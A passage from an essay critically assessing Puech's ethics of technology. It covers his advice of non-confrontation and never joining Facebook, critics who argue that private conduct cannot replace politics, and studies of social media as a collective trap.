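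These cases show that users can change technology without a campaign, but not that they usually change it for the better. Puech praises YouTube as a collaborative alternative to state and corporate television, yet Google had owned it since 2006 and made money from it through advertising. Von Hippel's innovators were often surgeons, keen mountain bikers or other people with unusual needs and the skill to build what they wanted. Their success is weak evidence of what happens when millions of people without such skills buy slightly less.

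Puech relies on the sum of many micro-actions. He quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1977 that he voted for an electricity company's whole system every time he switched on his typewriter. Puech says people vote this way when they drive a car or eat a steak, and vote differently when they cycle or eat lower on the food chain. He concedes that one person has no real power over the oil industry, but claims everyone has "full power" over their own travel, food and lifestyle, and some influence on the people around them. This claim overstates how freely people can choose their travel if they live far from work and have no bus.

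The comparison with voting is also misleading. Officials count votes, announce a result and give it legal force. But when steak sales fall, a supermarket can't tell whether its customers are worried about the climate, their health or the price, and it may cut the price and sell the steak to someone else. Wealthy shoppers also have more influence than poor ones because they can spend more.

In the chapter for Aagaard and colleagues, Puech argues that individual flourishing can add up to collective harmony. He compares this to an ecosystem or the Internet, which work imperfectly but without central direction. But uncoordinated choices can also cause a traffic jam, even when every driver has chosen sensibly. Puech would have to show which habits combine well and which interfere with each other, and he can't establish that by comparing them to ecosystems.

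Later research gives his view partial support. Wesche and Hendriks (2026) conclude in *Behaviour and the Individual in Sustainability Transitions* that individual actions and small groups significantly shape these transitions, but that systemic changes in technology and policy are also essential. The environmental social scientist Michael Maniates wrote a 2025 book on the promise and limits of lifestyle environmentalism. The interviewer in Earth911's *Author Michael Maniates on Why Green Shopping Isn't Enough* introduces him by saying that the gap between what people buy and what changes has never been wider.

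At the end of the 2013 article, Puech sums up his programme in four shifts:

- From the scholastic to the pragmatic. Ethicists should judge their work by what people do, and spend less effort deriving rules from principles.
- From the political to the ethical. Change should start with the conduct of users, and not with world summits or restrictions that governments impose.
- From delegation to personal sustainability and reappropriation. People should take back responsibility for essentials such as their time, health and education.
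- From avidity to frugality. People should learn to recognise when they have enough.

Puech's shift away from delegation needs limits that he does not supply, since a person with pneumonia should delegate treatment to a doctor. Critics have objected most to his shift from the political to the ethical, because it seems to replace politics with private virtue.

### Wanting a new phone

Puech opens his 2020 chapter in Wiltse's edited volume with a person infatuated with a new phone, and observes that such people often have no clear or consistent way to decide. He later recommends "detached attachment", which means noticing a bond and then choosing whether to keep it. He does not describe how the phone buyer would decide, so the middle of the following example is a reconstruction from his other texts.

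Suppose a teacher sees a new smartphone in a shop window and wants it. Following Puech, she notices that she is about to make an ethical choice and that the advertising has worked on her. She also notices her attachment to the phone in her pocket, which calms her when she is lost. She starts the reconstruction with Frankfurt's question and decides that she cares about talking to her sister abroad and taking pictures of her garden, both of which she can do with the old phone. She then follows Seneca's advice and counts the new phone's price in time, which comes to a week's work. She applies satiety and concludes that the phone she has is enough. Because Puech wants people to be accountable for their actions, she also considers that most of a smartphone's carbon emissions come from making it, so replacing it early does more harm than charging the old one for another year.

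She has the battery replaced and keeps the phone. Puech counts maintenance and repair among the micro-actions that matter. She may still admire the new model and be fond of the old one, but she did not decide on either feeling alone. If the old phone could no longer make calls, she could ask the same questions and decide to buy the new one.

In this example, satiety and accountability guide her choices more than detached attachment does. With detached attachment alone, she could examine her infatuation, endorse it and buy a new phone every year with a clear conscience. Detached attachment describes a good way of being attached to things, but she needs Puech's other values to decide which things to buy.

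### Never connecting to Facebook

In 2013 Puech gave much blunter advice about Facebook: "just don't connect, ever." He objected to the time it consumes, to the snobbery of ranking people by their number of "friends", and to a private company fencing off the centre of the digital commons, which he saw as the worst threat to the Internet's independence. Yet he didn't want a crusade against Facebook, and thought people only had to stay away from it.

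The advice is hard to square with his chapter for Loeve and colleagues, where he recommends a middle way between "bland adoption" and "flat rejection" and makes fun of people who brag about having no mobile phone. One could defend him on the grounds that Facebook is a single company's service, which a person can refuse while welcoming the Internet. His policy of non-confrontation, which means selecting, adapting or bypassing technologies instead of fighting them or giving in to them, also allows people to bypass some of them completely. But in 2013 he extended the advice to "Facebook-like sites" in general and condemned the technology behind them as contrary to basic Internet values, even if he does not want anyone to campaign against it.

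"Ever" also rules out the attention to circumstances that Puech asks for elsewhere. A father whose daughter's football club announces its matches only in a Facebook group would have to miss them or rely on another parent for the news. He could instead keep the app off his phone and check the group for five minutes on Fridays, which would be a good example of detached attachment. Puech had moved closer to this position by 2018, when he described people's involvement with Facebook as ambiguous and called for a pluralist ethics to address it in his chapter for Aagaard and colleagues.

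## What critics dispute and how Puech answers

Critics have argued with Puech mainly about his 2008 French book and his 2015 article on non-confrontation. The 2016 book attracted much less comment. Searches in English found no journal review of it, and PhilArchive lists none under its title. The praise from Borgmann and Michelfelder comes from the publisher's promotional copy, where Borgmann writes that the philosophy of technology "needs new life" and that Puech supplies it. The older criticism still matters for the 2016 book because Puech kept the ideas that provoked it, above all his preference for personal conduct over politics.

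Soon after publication, Puech began looking for others to work on related questions. In autumn 2016 he contacted Heather Wiltse, a design researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, and suggested a session for the Society for Philosophy and Technology's 2017 conference in Darmstadt. The session became a double panel, and Puech then urged her to turn it into a book, *Relating to Things*, which Wiltse writes would not exist without his initiative. Yoni Van Den Eede, one of its contributors, had discussed the 2008 book in the 2014 symposium.

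### The case for not fighting

In the 2015 article, Puech describes the art of living with technology as an "existential virtuosity", a skill in conducting one's own life. He wants it to change technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects to help people decide what to do about it. *Foundations of Science* published two commentaries on the article and a reply. Erik Paredis asks in the title of his commentary which wisdom can change the world. In the other, Swierstra, a philosopher at Maastricht University, lays out Puech's argument and explains why it does not persuade him.

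Puech starts from a self that technology has disrupted. Modern people have so much, and can get it so easily, that they become indecisive and lose their way. They cannot solve this by defeating technology, since people and their tools constantly shape each other. While those who fight a technology act for negative reasons, such as the harm it does, those who practise the art of living select, adapt and reappropriate technologies for positive reasons, such as sustainability or ease of use. Swierstra quotes the slogan Puech adopts for this approach, "Don't confront the system, but bypass it".

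Suppose an office introduces a chat program that interrupts everyone all day. One employee answers every message at once, and another campaigns to have the program removed. A third practises non-confrontation by turning off the notifications, telling her colleagues that she reads messages at eleven and four, and using the program for the one thing it does well, sharing files.

Swierstra likes much of this. He connects Puech with biologists and social scientists who have stopped treating competition as the basis of social life, such as Frans de Waal, who studied moral behaviour in apes. He also places Puech in a long revolt against Plato's ranking of contemplation above practical activity. Swierstra thinks older philosophers of technology kept this ranking and therefore worried that objects would come to rule their users. Puech avoids that worry because he doesn't think either has to rule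 the other.

Swierstra objects by asking four questions: what the problem is and who has it, what counts as confrontation, whom Puech is arguing against, and whether the art of living should replace political and ethical assessment or add to it.

### What counts as confrontation

Swierstra takes confrontation, in Puech's sense, to mean opposing something for negative reasons, and he doubts that anyone can separate negative reasons from positive ones in practice. A couple might sell their car to get more exercise and to stop polluting their street. It would be odd to call the sale confrontational for one reason and non-confrontational for the other. Swierstra adds that confrontation does not always disturb the self. He says he travels to disrupt his routines without confronting anybody, and sometimes picks a debate to keep his convictions from being disturbed.

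Puech could instead call people non-confrontational when they try to change only what they do themselves, not what others do. Cleaning with vinegar would then be non-confrontational, unlike picketing a detergent factory. This distinction is clearer, but it would make some of his heroes confrontational. Puech emphasises that Thoreau and Gandhi practised self-reform, but Thoreau also went to jail for refusing to pay a tax to a government that upheld slavery, and Gandhi led a march to break the British salt laws.

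Swierstra also notices that Puech's remedy does not match his diagnosis. The people whom abundance has left without direction accept technology too readily, yet Puech prescribes non-confrontation, which sounds like advice for critics who resist it too much. Puech has a partial answer, since his policy rules out giving in as well as fighting. It can therefore teach eager consumers to be selective and angry critics to stop fighting. But Puech needs a separate argument for each lesson, because showing that consumers buy too much does not show that critics are wrong to fight.

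Swierstra also questions whether disruption is bad at all. He considers it a condition of learning, and points out that Puech himself approves of challenging confrontation because challenging it is ethically disruptive. Kant, the subject of Puech's 1990 book, argued in 1784 that antagonism between people drives them to develop their talents. Swierstra would like a world safe enough to allow a great deal of disruption and productive confrontation.

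### Whether politics can stay out

Puech's 2008 book contains a section called "Désuétude de la politique", the obsolescence of politics. Goeminne responded in the 2014 symposium by asking whether anyone can keep the political "off the practice ground". He had already proposed a "politics of the imaginable", which treats everyday practices with things as a central concern for sustainability. For example, a girl who grows up in a suburb without pavements or buses learns from her parents to drive everywhere, but planners and voters created the conditions for that habit, and she may find it hard to imagine living any other way. If Goeminne is right, examining such a habit closely will lead to political questions.

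Swierstra suspects that Puech wants personal strategies to replace political and ethical ones, which he thinks the world cannot do without. "We won't solve climate change by growing our own vegetables", he writes. He understands the temptation, because gardening is on a human scale and gives instant gratification. The pandemic supports his point. Governments kept billions of people at home for weeks, and many stopped flying and commuting, yet energy-related carbon dioxide emissions fell by only 5.8% in 2020, according to the International Energy Agency. People changed their travel far more than most would volunteer to, but most power stations, steelworks and boilers kept running.

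In the 2008 book, Puech replies that power also works from the bottom up, when individuals withdraw their consent. The 1955–56 bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, is a good test of this idea because the boycotters bypassed a technology. Black residents stayed off the city's segregated buses for more than a year. They could keep this up because organisers ran a car pool with hundreds of vehicles. Segregation on the buses ended after federal courts ruled against it. Withdrawing consent mattered, but so did the organisation and the lawsuit.

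Swierstra extends his objection to Puech's Asian sources. He admits that he is no expert, but asks whether Buddhism is too conformist, an art of living for people who could control very little of their world. Technology has put much more within human control, even though people often present it as inevitable. The suggestion of conformism is unfair to Sulak Sivaraksa, a Thai social critic and one of the Buddhists Puech cites, who has faced arrest and exile for opposing his country's rulers. However, that opposition also makes him a poor model for non-confrontation.

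The harshest charges in the symposium seem to come from Bregham Dalgliesh, since the notes containing them refer readers to Dalgliesh's 2013 work for a fuller account of Foucault. Dalgliesh argues that Puech misreads the American tradition of civil disobedience, because early Americans had to rely on themselves when they had few state institutions. Dalgliesh adds that advising people to rely on themselves today supports neoliberalism, which shifts responsibility from the state to individuals and markets. For Dalgliesh, this advice recalls Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no such thing as society.

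Puech's aims are not neoliberal, as his call for frugality and his defence of the digital commons show, but a company can still agree with his advice for its own reasons. In the 2000s the oil company BP promoted a personal carbon footprint calculator, which encouraged people to look at their own habits instead of BP's products. Puech needs to distinguish his call for responsibility from BP's, most obviously by saying what companies and governments are responsible for as well.

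Swierstra suggests doing that by letting people's everyday tinkering with technology inform both the ethical assessment of technology and political decisions about the conditions for good technology. In the office example, the employee's two fixed times for reading messages could become evidence for a rule about notifications. Puech could accept this and keep almost everything he says about habits, but he would have to give up the idea that ethics can do without politics.

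### A man on his own

Dalgliesh also finds that *Homo Sapiens Technologicus* never mentions gender, and takes this as a sign that its hero is the self-sufficient man of liberal philosophy. Puech replied that he used masculine pronouns because French readers in 2008 would have found feminine pronouns as the rule strongly ideological, and that this would have been counterproductive. His reply explains the pronouns but doesn't answer the larger complaint. A woman looking after a baby and a sick father has little control over her time, and a philosopher who starts with her would probably write less about autonomy. Puech's later use of care ethics answers the complaint better, since care ethicists start from people's dependence on each other.

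The dispute over Foucault is more evenly balanced. Dalgliesh accuses Puech of separating techniques of the self from the struggles for power in which Foucault placed them. Puech has some support in Foucault's late work, including a 1984 interview in which Foucault said care for the self comes ethically before care for others. But Foucault was describing Greeks who often cared for themselves in order to govern. He discussed at length a Platonic dialogue in which Socrates tells the young Alcibiades to look after himself before trying to lead Athens. Puech can borrow the exercises, but Foucault gives him no reason to think they make politics unnecessary.

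Some of Dalgliesh's complaints concern style. He says Puech examines his own experience with great care but often writes as if he were a detached observer of everybody else, including people who find reflection a heavy burden. Dalgliesh also finds Puech too fond of chiasmus, which means repeating a phrase with its parts reversed, as in "we make our tools and our tools make us". He thinks Puech sometimes uses it in place of an argument.

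### When one person leaves alone

Much of this dispute depends on whether personal conduct adds up to structural change. In the 2008 book, Puech draws on *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling's study of how individual choices combine, for the idea that people can act alone while aware of belonging to an implicit collective. But Schelling is best known for cases in which the combined result is something nobody wanted. He observed that ice hockey players went without helmets because the others did, although many would have welcomed a rule requiring them. Such a rule would solve the problem without any player having to become wiser.

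Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2023 working paper on social media as a "collective trap". They asked more than a thousand American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and carried out some of the choices. If everyone else stayed, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would pay an average of $28 to have themselves and the other students at their university off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. The study does not discuss Puech, and it measures what students would accept or pay over four weeks, which may differ from what they would think after a year.

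These figures are strong evidence against "just don't connect, ever" as a way to bring about structural change. A student can decide that her habit is bad for her and still have good reason to stay, because leaving on her own would cut her off from her friends. Puech's advice can nevertheless help the person who follows it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Although most of their friends stayed on the site, deactivating freed about an hour a day for participants and made them slightly happier, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

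So the kind of habit a person is changing matters. Someone who drives less saves the same amount of fuel whether or not the neighbours drive less too, though a single household saves little. Leaving a social network gets easier as others leave, so people do better if they go together. In the American "Wait Until 8th" campaign, parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before eighth grade, and the pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same school year have signed. This is close to what Puech admired in Ostrom's cases. The parents bypass the phone companies without fighting them, but they have to organise first.

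Designers can help people see that they are acting together. In Wiltse's volume, Holly Robbins discusses a charging station for electric cars where drivers turn dials to request an amount of power and a time. A screen shows how much energy the grid is likely to have that day and how each request affects the other cars at the station. A driver who can wait until morning can see who benefits from the delay. Puech wants users to have this awareness, which a designer has provided in this case.

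### Who is free to practise it

The other main disagreement is whether everyone can live as Puech recommends. Swierstra doubts that abundance and ease trouble all classes equally, and suspects that Puech's "modern self" is mostly middle or upper class. Dalgliesh suggests that for people without money, Puech's freedom to choose one's way of life may be as empty as freedom in Keith Joseph's sense. Joseph, a British Conservative politician, held that poverty is not a lack of freedom. On his view, people who cannot afford dinner at the Peninsula Hotel are still free to eat there.

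In his response to the symposium, Puech cited figures on who owns computers and other connected devices. He acknowledged Africa lagged behind, but thought mobile and shared access were growing fast. He was right about the growth, but owning a phone does not give anyone much choice about how to use it. A courier who receives deliveries through an employer's app cannot put the phone away at dinner during a shift.

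Puech also pointed to "generativity", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for a technology's capacity to let its users produce things its makers never planned. A personal computer is generative because anyone can write a program for it. This supports Puech's claim that users have real power. However, Zittrain introduced the term partly to warn that open computers were giving way to devices that their makers control remotely, which users can adapt much less.

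Some technologies leave certain people no room for non-confrontation. Robert Rosenberger's chapter in Wiltse's collection discusses hostile design, such as a New York subway bench and spikes on a San Francisco ledge, which are designed to stop people from lying or sitting down. A commuter can ignore the bench, but a homeless man who needs to sleep cannot select or adapt it. If he bypasses it, he may find the next one the same, so he needs someone to confront the transport authority.

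### The people behind Alexa

Michelfelder, who praised the 2016 book, recommends patience with Alexa but also warns about Amazon's interest in users' personal information. Puech leaves it mainly to users to deal with such commercial bonds.

Wiltse gives a wider reason for Michelfelder's concern in the introduction to the volume. She compares connected devices to Jeeves, the tactful butler in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who always knows what his employer needs. Unlike Jeeves, these devices report to advertisers. Wiltse quotes an executive at GroundTruth, a location-tracking company, who said the firm studies where people have been and where they are going "in order to influence what they're going to do next". Many devices' interfaces also make it hard to refuse data collection.

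Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to transcribe recordings of Alexa users to improve the software. Someone skilled at detached attachment could notice that Alexa's voice soothed her and decide to keep it. But she could not discover by attention alone that a stranger might be typing out her words, and would need a journalist, or a law that made Amazon tell her, to find out.
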